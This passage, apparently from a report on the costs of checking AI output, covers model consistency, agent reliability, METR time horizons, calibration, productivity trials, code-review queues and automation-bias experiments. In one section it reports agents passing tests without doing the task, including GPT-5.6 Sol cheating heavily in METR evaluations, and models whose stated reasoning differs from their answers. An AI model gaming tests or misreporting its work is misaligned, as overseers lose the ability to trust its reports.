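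The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would get a whole family of questions right, which meant answering each of the four versions correctly on all four tries. The top five averaged about 86% on this measure, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that the models rarely lack the ability to solve these tasks, because each of the top five solved every family at least once in 16 attempts. That test is easy to pass, since a model can pass it without ever solving the version it finds hard. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries. In four tries, it was right every time on 97.5% of questions and at least once on 97.9%. Four runs would therefore have disagreed on only 0.4% of questions, compared with 31% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the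 weakest of the 18 models. Nearly all of Astra's mistakes were on questions it got wrong every time, so rerunning it would not have exposed them.

A correct answer to one question is also weak evidence that a model will answer a near-identical one correctly. When one of the top 12 models failed anywhere in a family of four versions, it usually failed on only one and solved the other three on all six runs. Different models often failed on the same version, as 15 of the 18 did in one family. In families where at least three models failed, the hardest version accounted for 61% of the failed attempts on average, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures fell on a random version. This supports Catalini and colleagues' assumption that an AI reviewer shares blind spots with the AI it reviews, though the overlap is far from complete.

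People are poor at guessing where models will make errors. Across 19 types of question, those that people found harder tended to be easier for models (a rank correlation of −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models did badly at counting objects and reading text in images. Visual perception errors made up 73% of wrong answers. In 40% of the failed cases, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. A manager who carefully checks a model's reasoning about delivery terms but skips its count of ticked boxes in a scanned bid may therefore miss the likelier error.

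The 2% to 4% error rates do not apply to everyday work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. A single person answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly. Nobody tested people repeatedly on all the variants, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%.

### Agents run five times on the same task

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on multi-step tasks from two benchmarks. The 165 tasks in GAIA involve web research and handling files. The 26 tasks they used from τ-bench simulate customer service requests, such as refunds and booking changes. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions in five ways, changed data formats and made tools fail at random with 20% probability.

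Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over those two years. The combined reliability score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the same request was reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task. The newest models in the study, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are some way behind today's best. Kelly and colleagues' results suggest that the leading models have since become quite consistent on single questions, which are an easier test than tasks with dozens of steps.

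Newer models also broke fewer rules, and most violations did little or moderate harm. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their combined score so that an average does not hide rare disasters. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) likewise describes agent failures as mostly benign and occasionally catastrophic. Running 26 tasks five times gives 130 runs, which is too few to measure the rate of catastrophic failures. Even if all 130 went well, the true rate could still be about 2%.

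### Finished work and longer tasks

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring what an employer buys. It gives agents projects that clients paid freelancers to do, and counts how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. By November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 21.3% and Fable 5.2 41.3%. Fable 5.2 still fell below the professional's standard on nearly six projects in ten, and the score does not show by how much. A client might repair one failed project in ten minutes and have to start another from scratch, and these are very different losses in the cost model.

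METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, measures the length of task an agent can handle. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, at which it should succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it should succeed four times in five. Neither is the time the agent itself takes, which is usually much shorter. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these figures from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026:

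| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

Horizons have doubled about every 129 days, so later models have probably far exceeded these figures. The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is likely to persist, because the two have grown at similar rates. A firm that can accept failure half the time could give the Mythos model tasks that require two days of an expert's work, but a firm that needs success 80% of the time has to keep to tasks of about three hours. The choice of threshold can also change which model looks better. Opus 4.6 has almost twice Gemini 3.1 Pro's horizon at 50% but a shorter one at 80%, although the 80%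 estimates are too uncertain to rank the two with confidence.

Both horizons come from one fitted curve. In the notation of METR (2026), the horizon at success rate *p* is

*h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For the Mythos model β works out at about 0.8. The same curve would then put its 90% horizon at a little over an hour and its 99% horizon at between three and four minutes. METR does not publish a 99% figure, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could distort it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives another reason for caution. In a reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AIs, tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the AIs as tasks that take 30. The smooth curve is least trustworthy in just the range where a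 firm might look for work safe enough to leave unchecked.

Estimates of the longest time horizons are also uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 and warns that the test has few very long tasks. A pseudonymous reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human completion times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3 but would hardly change the doubling time.

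A model that succeeds at half of its tasks can still be consistent on many of them. GPT-5's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded at a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who knew which group each task belonged to could skip much of the review.

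METR's tasks are mostly software work with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November 2026 with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Recommending a supplier calls for judgement too, so a time horizon measured on code probably overstates how well a model would do it.

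### How errors compound

Long tasks are hard partly because small error rates compound. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents often struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step. If steps are independent and one mistake ruins the task, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p* to the power *n*, where *p* is the probability that each step succeeds. At 99% per step, a task of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time. Raising that to 90% takes about 99.9% per step.

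Real agents can notice and fix mistakes, which lets them finish more tasks. An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of steps but fixes half its mistakes finishes 61% of 100-step tasks, and one that fixes nine in ten finishes 90%. Mistakes may also cluster in a few tasks. At the same 1% rate, ten 100-step tasks contain ten mistakes on average, and if all ten fall in one task, the other nine succeed.

In Rabanser and colleagues' experiment with broken tools, most models kept nearly all their accuracy, which is some evidence that agents recover from errors. But a tool that times out usually returns an error message, while an agent that misreads a price gets no such message and may use the wrong figure for the rest of the task.

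METR's figures provide a rough check on the simple formula. If an agent failed at a constant rate per hour of task length, its 80% horizon would be 32% of its 50% horizon. For the four models in the table, it is 10% to 23%. So agents fail more often on fairly short tasks than a constant failure rate implies, and succeed more often on very long ones. Differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length would produce this pattern, and so would agents recovering from their errors. A firm therefore can't predict an agent's performance on a long job from its error rate on single steps, and has to test it on whole jobs.

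### Whether stated confidence can be relied on

If a model could flag doubtful drafts, the manager would need to check far fewer. A well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. *Discrimination* is how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

Suppose a model drafts 100 bid comparisons, gets ten wrong and reports 90% confidence in every one. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help the manager find the ten errors. Now suppose it reports 96% confidence on 75 drafts, of which three are wrong, and 72% on the other 25, of which seven are wrong. Calibration is still perfect, but a quarter of the drafts now contain 70% of the mistakes. If it had instead reported 99% and 95% on the same two groups, it would be overconfident by an average of eight percentage points, but the manager would still know which 25 drafts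 to read first. A warning flag of the kind described in the cost models depends on discrimination, the ability to separate likely errors from the rest, and a firm with good records can correct for overconfidence on its own.

Combined measures can hide the difference between a model whose confidence is uninformative and one that picks out risky drafts. Rabanser and colleagues measure predictability as one minus the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. In this example, the first model would score 0.91 and the second 0.92.

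Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, and in some of the newest models it had got worse. If a model has good calibration but poor discrimination, its confidence ratings may reflect its overall error rate fairly well without showing which answers are wrong. Part of the overconfidence measured in earlier tests came from faulty test tasks. Of the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench, 24 contained errors such as wrong answer keys, so an agent could be confident in a correct answer that was marked wrong. Calibration scores rose when the researchers removed those tasks.

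In ordinary use, few people ask a model for its confidence as a percentage, so its wording has to convey any doubt. Kelly and colleagues used an AI judge to check wrong answers for hedging, meaning an expression of doubt or an alternative answer. Most wrong answers had no hedging. Anthropic's models hedged in 39% of them, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. A second judge found less hedging, but the three companies ranked in the same order. Kelly and colleagues did not count hedges in correct answers, so Anthropic's models may be better at recognizing their errors or may just hedge more in general.

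### Whether reports of finished work can be relied on

A model that writes "I checked every figure against the bids" gives the manager a reason not to check. The best evidence on whether such reports can be believed is indirect. It comes from METR's reviews of agents that passed a test without doing the task as intended. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs scored as successes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much that in June 2026 METR could not settle on its time horizon, a measure of how long a task it can complete. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 if it counted cheating as success.

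These figures count cases of cheating, but not how often the models admitted to it. The cheating makes a passed test weak evidence that the work is finished. METR relies on several people to read the runs that software has flagged, and an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks.

Reading the steps a model writes out is not a reliable way to check its answer either. Kelly and colleagues found 132 cases in which a model, usually a small one, made a mistake while carrying out a simple procedure on text. In 42 of them, the model worked out the correct result but then gave a different final answer.

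Anthropic writes that during long jobs Fable 5.2 sets up checks on its own work and flags findings it could not reproduce. This describes what the company saw in its own testing, and it gives no rate. A manager deciding how far to trust a model's report would need to know how often the checks it reports were never run.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's public Model Spec, revised in October 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants models to be truthful about what they know, what they do and what they are uncertain about. On dependence, OpenAI wants models to strengthen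 people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new version of the spec with the old. Under the new version, a model should warn users about consequences they have overlooked but leave the decision to them. It should make its actions easy to understand, support correction and shutdown, and treat side effects as real even when the task looks like a test. Users can now switch off the rule that models should control and report side effects, a change Mowshowitz regrets. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little help with hard cases. An example of a hard case would be a manager who wants a summary by five o'clock, without caveats.

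Anthropic's counterpart to the Spec is the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, the document mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but sets firm rules for some high-stakes cases. When aims conflict, Claude should generally put safety first, meaning it should not undermine appropriate human oversight. Anthropic's reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values without detecting it.

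Both documents describe aims. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully follow the new Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report citing Reuters. Even a model that followed it perfectly could give a wrong answer without expressing doubt, because honesty about uncertainty helps only when the model has some sign that it may be wrong.

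## Productivity studies that count the time spent checking

A study that times only the drafting overstates how much time an AI model saves. In the bid example, using the AI is twelve times as fast as working by hand if only drafting is counted, but at a 10% error rate it is only 1.4 times as fast once review, redone drafts and missed mistakes are included. Some studies of real work include the time users spend checking and correcting output, but fewer include the time a colleague then spends reviewing it. Most studies leave out repairs made months later, which are hard to trace to their cause.

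### METR's trials of software developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial, run for METR, with 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

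Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed AI had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%.

The developers reported their working time both before and after a colleague reviewed their pull request, a proposed change to a project's shared code. The 19% therefore includes their own checking, their corrections and any changes the reviewer asked for, but not the reviewer's time or any repairs after the change was added. Developers produced 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI, so their reviewers may have had more to read.

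Checking explains only part of the slowdown. In screen recordings that the researchers labelled, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. Without that time, tasks with AI would still have taken roughly 8% longer than tasks without it. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and they also spent time prompting and waiting for the ones they rejected. Becker and colleagues list five likely causes of the slowdown: the AI's low reliability, over-optimism about AI, the developers' familiarity with their code, the size of the projects, and unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked.

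Those models are long out of date, and in August 2025 METR (2026) began a second trial with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks AI probably sped developers up, and by more than the trial measured.

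METR's main reason is that the trial lost the people and tasks for which AI helped most. More developers refused to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Suppose AI halves the time for three of a developer's ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other seven. It saves 15% of the total time, but if the developer holds back those three tasks, the trial will measure no saving.

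Coding agents also made time harder to measure. Developers often worked on something else while an agent ran, and some found it hard to say how long each task had taken. If an agent runs for an hour and the developer then spends ten minutes checking its output, the task takes seventy minutes from start to finish but only ten minutes of the developer's attention.

In a separate analysis, METR (2026) examined transcripts of seven technical staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026, and estimated that their tasks would have taken about 1.5 to 13 times as long without it. The analyst treats these figures as a soft upper bound and thinks the true productivity gain is substantially lower, partly because doing some tasks ten times faster doesn't create ten times as much value.

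### When an expert has to redo the failures

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, calculated how much time OpenAI's models would save professionals who review the output and redo what fails. If the expert tries the model once and starts again by hand when the result isn't good enough, the expected time is

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

where *M* is the model's running time, *R* the review time (109 minutes on average), *H* the time to do the task by hand (404 minutes, by the experts' own estimates), and *w* the share of tasks on which graders preferred the model's work to a professional's.

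| Model | Model's work preferred | Speed-up without review | One try, then redo by hand | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

*Speed relative to an expert working alone. A figure below 1 means that using the model takes longer.*

With these review times, a model has to succeed on at least 27% of tasks for trying it to save any time. GPT-4o succeeds less often than that, and o4-mini only slightly more often. Counting review time also shrinks the cost savings, which for GPT-5 fall from a factor of 474 to 1.18 with one try, or 1.63 with repeated tries.

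No expert actually worked this way, and the calculation is strict in assuming that an expert would redo any work that lost to a professional's. When other experts looked again at GPT-5's losing work, they most often rated it acceptable but weaker. They rated about 29% of it bad or catastrophic, which is at most 18% of everything GPT-5 produced. If an expert redid only that 18%, the speed-up from a single try would be about 2.2 instead of 1.12. The calculation also treats all the time spent reviewing the AI's work as extra, although firms often review people's work too.

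In other respects the calculation is generous, because it assumes that the reviewer catches every failure. It also leaves out the time needed to write a full brief, though GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut its instructions to 42% of their original length. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that they also exclude losses from catastrophic mistakes, which made up about 3% of the losing work, or at most 2% of all output. If the reviewer missed one in five of these, an average loss of some 200 hours per missed catastrophe would cancel the single-try method's saving of about 43 minutes per task.

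The figures for repeated tries assume that each new attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. Strong models often fail the same question on every run, which would make repeated tries less useful. But an expert who explains what went wrong can make the next attempt more likely to succeed.

GPT-5 is more than a year old, and later models succeed more often. If review time stayed the same, a model that succeeded on 80% of tasks would make the expert about 2.1 times as fast.

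### Estimates for the whole economy

Anthropic has made a similar correction to its estimates of economic growth. It first calculated from conversations with Claude that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth over a decade, but that calculation could not account for work outside the conversation, such as checking Claude's answers. In its January 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic responded to the criticism that it had ignored reliability by multiplying the time saved on each task by how often the task succeeded. Claude itself estimated the success rates and how long each task would take with and without AI.

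The estimate fell from 1.8 points to 1.2 for the Claude.ai chat service and to 1.0 for the programming interface that businesses build on. Anthropic also considered whether the tasks that AI speeds up least might limit the gains from speeding up the rest of a job, as classroom hours limit what a teacher gains from faster lesson planning. Under one assumption about how strong this limit is, the estimates fell further, to 0.8 and 0.6.

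Anthropic multiplies its estimated savings by the success rate, which allows for failures but adds no time for finding them. Suppose a one-hour task takes ten minutes with AI and succeeds two times in three. Anthropic measures savings on a logarithmic scale, so its adjustment treats the task as taking about 18 minutes. A worker who had to redo every failure by hand would average 30 minutes. Ten minutes of checking per task would raise that to 40. Anthropic's method makes more sense if workers use AI only for the parts of a task it does well, an interpretation the company suggests.

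The total also depends heavily on which tasks Anthropic includes. The 1.8-point figure covers only tasks that appear at least 200 times in a million conversations. Including tasks that appear as few as 15 times would raise it to roughly 5 points, a much larger change than the adjustment for reliability makes. The adjusted figures are therefore better evidence that failures remove at least a third of the apparent gain than they are of how fast the economy will grow.

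### What Anthropic's own staff delegate

In *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. Yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. They described working back and forth with Claude and checking its output, especially when the stakes were high. The 20% figure is approximate, because some may have taken "fully delegate" to mean no checking and others light checking.

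The engineers tended to delegate work that was easy to check, self-contained or boring, and code whose quality didn't matter much, such as throwaway debugging code. They also used Claude for simple tasks in areas they knew little about. One praised it for "everything where validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort", a comparison the cost model expresses as the ratio of *v* to *h*. They mostly kept strategy and design decisions for themselves. One didn't use Claude for jobs of less than ten minutes, and another found that explaining the background took longer than doing the work.

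Most respondents reported saving time, but some spent much longer on tasks when they used Claude because they had to debug and clean up its code and understand code they hadn't written. Anthropic suggests that the people who saved time were the ones who gave Claude tasks they could check quickly. The interviews fit that explanation, but nobody tested it by assigning tasks at random.

The respondents worked for the company that makes Claude, and their answers were not anonymous, so they may have exaggerated the benefits. The survey also doesn't show what they did with the time they saved, and some of it may have gone into reviewing more of Claude's output. Usage logs show that people stepped in less often, but not how carefully they read the results. Between February and August 2025, the average length of the longest run of actions Claude Code took in a session without human input rose from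 about 10 to 21.

### Queues for code review

When developers produce more code, their colleagues have more to review. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the company's code output per engineer had tripled in a year by March 2026, and review had become a bottleneck. Customers told Anthropic that reviewers skimmed many pull requests instead of reading them closely. The page advertises an automated reviewer, which Anthropic runs on nearly all its own pull requests. After the company introduced it, the share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, though this doesn't show how many errors the comments caught.

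*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows one company that told its developers to double their output with AI. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, and AI wrote about 90% of them. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. AI-written changes waited longer for review than other changes of similar size by the same person in the same month. The company later sent many changes through AI review and automatic approval, which shortened the wait for those changes, but substantive human review remained slower than before.

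The share of changes that developers had to undo appears to have fallen even as the queues grew longer. Pull requests per developer grew 1.8 times, while those that reversed an earlier change grew 1.4 times. Counting reversals misses errors that nobody has noticed yet and errors that developers fixed in other ways.

Faros, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, has data on many more companies. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) relays its 2025 figures for more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but review took 91% longer. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) covers 22,000 developers and associates greater use of AI with 34% more completed tasks, 54% more bugs per developer and a fivefold rise in median review time. The wait for a first review also grew, by 157%, according to Faros' *AI is making engineers faster.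 So why does everything feel slower?*

These review times measure how long work takes to move through a team, so a fivefold rise doesn't mean that reviewers spend five times as long reading. Teams weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so heavy users may differ in other ways. Faros also reports that 31% more pull requests were merged without review, but if the total number of merged pull requests rose by more than 31%, as it did in the 2025 figures, the unreviewed share fell.

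Faros and the single-company study differ on quality. Faros found that incidents per pull request more than tripled. The single-company study measured reversed changes instead, and the companies were different, so both results can be right. Both found that review has slowed down. Timing only the author, as METR's trials did, would miss the extra load on reviewers and the delay before anyone can use the code.

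### What workers report

Reviewers report the same pressure in surveys. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of respondents said more pull requests had needed review since AI-written ones became common, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. About a quarter called low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a major problem. Developers at a large multinational company, surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), also blamed pressure to produce more and authors who took too little care over their own changes. Those who used AI to help with reviews reported no less difficulty keeping up. AI may still have helped them, since the most overloaded reviewers may have been the most likely to adopt it.

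Workers' estimates of how much time AI saves them are less trustworthy. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and managers, between February and April 2026. At the median, they reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR asked. One reason for the gap is that people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. If a purchasing manager spends an hour using AI to make a chart of supplier prices that would have taken ten hours by hand, AI seems to have saved nine hours, but if the manager would never have made the chart without AI, it added an hour of work.

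METR found other signs of exaggeration. Its own staff, many of whom knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents reported gains of tenfold or more on at least two measures of value. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

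To estimate time saved, people have to imagine doing the same job without AI, and they may remember the quick draft better than the scattered minutes they spent correcting it. The developers in the 2025 trial misjudged AI's effect on their task time by about 40 percentage points, even though they recorded their time on every task.

People's own reports of how much they check can be unreliable. "I always check" could mean reading every line or glancing at the first page, and employees have a reason to say it if company policy requires checks. Respondents also can't report lapses they never noticed. METR asked its respondents how they review AI output but had not analysed the answers when it published the results. Even an accurate count of checks would not show what share of errors people catch. Better evidence would come from screen recordings for the time spent checking, and from errors planted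 in the output for the share caught.

### When the gains survive checking

AI is most likely to save time overall when its output takes much less time to check than to produce, and when a missed error does little harm. Errors also have to be easy to spot. A flaw in a plausible design is harder to notice than a bug that makes code crash. A security engineer at Anthropic described a proposal from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", like the work of a talented junior engineer, and someone with less experience might have approved it.

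Skilled users succeed with AI more often. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used Claude to rate users' expertise in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. It counted a session as a verified success if there was hard evidence that it had worked, such as passing tests or the user's confirmation. Novices reached this standard in 15% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or above in 28% to 33%. When a session ran into trouble, experts reached it 15% of the time and novices 4%. Anthropic (2026) likewise found that people who had used Claude for longer were more likely to get successful responses.

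Part of the gap may come from how Anthropic measured expertise. Claude based its ratings partly on what users asked it to verify and whether they corrected its mistakes. The results may therefore show that people who check more succeed more often, however much they know about the subject. Careful users may also leave more evidence of success, for example by running tests.

Becker and colleagues found that AI slowed developers down more on tasks they knew well. Skill makes people better at reviewing work, but it also makes them faster at doing it by hand. If the purchasing manager could compare the bids unaided in 25 minutes, even a perfect AI would save no time, because instructing it and reviewing the draft would take just as long. The people who gain most know enough to judge the output but would take a long time to produce it themselves.

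Choosing low-stakes work that is easy to check also limits the value of the time saved. Anthropic's staff estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done otherwise. This included useful testing and documentation, as well as "nice-to-have" tools such as data dashboards. A firm can save many hours on work like this and still gain little, because it would never have paid anyone to do it by hand.

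## Laboratory studies of people monitoring reliable machines

Productivity studies record how long people spend checking, but they rarely show what people miss, because nobody knows where all the errors are. Psychologists in the 1990s avoided this problem by building simulations where they controlled every failure. In the standard experiment, a person does several tasks at once on a computer screen, usually in a simplified cockpit simulation. An automated system handles one of the tasks, or alerts the person when something needs doing, and the experimenter makes it fail at chosen moments. The instruments that reveal the failure stay in view, so anyone who looks at the right time can catch it.

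### Steady automation and divided attention

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to notice any malfunction the routine missed. The routine caught a constant share of malfunctions for some participants, either high or low, while for others the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

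After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. But when monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, regardless of how the routine's reliability varied. They were able to see the failures, and missed them only when they also had to attend to steering and fuel.

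The experiment shows most directly that people monitor automation less well when its performance stays constant, perhaps because a system that keeps changing gives them a reason to keep looking. It is often cited as proof that reliable machines make people careless, but some of the people with constant automation had a system that was consistently poor. A purchasing manager who checks AI drafts between phone calls, using a model that performs about the same every week, is in much the same position as the people with constant automation, who did worst.

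### Missing what the machine misses, and following it when it is wrong

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people with and without an automated aid. Aviation Today wrote in *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) that their results should "set off alarm bells" about cockpit design. Skitka describes the experiment in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA.

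Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or when a gauge went into its red zone, where it stayed for ten seconds. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka warned these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map never were. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

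An *omission error* is failing to notice an event because the aid did not announce it. A *commission error* is following a wrong instruction that the other instruments contradict. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

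| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

*Average per student. The figure of 6.0 comes from subtracting the other two groups of events from the total.*

The students with the aid did better overall. They gave about 11 more correct responses than the students without it on the events it handled well, and about six fewer on the other twelve. They would have been better off without the aid only if a mistake on one of those twelve events was more than about 1.8 times as harmful as any other mistake. In a real cockpit it might be, because an event that the warning system misses may also be one that nobody planned for.

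Students relied heavily on the aid but underestimated its accuracy, so overconfidence in it does not explain their errors. The aid was right 94% of the time, both in announcing events and in its instructions, but students put both figures at around 82%. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and waypoints made more errors of both kinds. The aid did not make the work feel easier or improve the students' steering, so it is hard to argue that they neglected the gauges in order to fly better.

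### When there is rarely anything to find

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in images that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the bags contained one, and 30% when one bag in a hundred did. Psychologists call this rise in misses the *low-prevalence effect*, where prevalence is the share of items that contain a target. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in a tenth of images or fewer. Practice on the job does not remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards.

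People also adjust to how rare each particular target is. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) analysed an airport-screening game and found that detection rose with the logarithm of an item's frequency. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, the game had 78 illegal items, 30 of which each turned up less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted those 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Some of the gap may exist because players had little chance to learn what the rarest items looked like. People checking an AI's work would also have little chance to learn what its rarest mistakes look like. A manager who often corrects wrong totals in bid comparisons may be good at catching those and still miss the one draft in a thousand where the AI confuses two suppliers with similar names.

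### Reluctance to report or failure to see

A reviewer can miss more errors because they have become less willing to call something an error, or because they have become worse at telling errors from sound work. Signal detection theory separates these two causes.

Suppose that reading a draft leaves the manager with some amount of suspicion. For sound drafts, suspicion follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For faulty drafts, the curve has the same width but its mean is *d′* ("d-prime"), which measures the manager's *sensitivity*. The manager rejects a draft when suspicion exceeds a threshold *c*, called the *criterion*. If Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, then

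detection rate = Φ(*d′* − *c*)

false alarm rate = Φ(−*c*)

A manager who sets a higher criterion for flagging errors catches fewer of them but also raises fewer false alarms. When sensitivity falls, errors are harder to tell from correct output, so the manager catches fewer errors for any given number of false alarms.

The best criterion depends on how common errors are. In the bid example, rejecting a sound draft wastes *h* minutes and catching a faulty one saves *L* − *h*, so at an error rate of *e* the criterion that wastes least time is

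*c* = *d′*/2 + (1/*d′*) ln[((1 − *e*)/*e*) × *h*/(*L* − *h*)]

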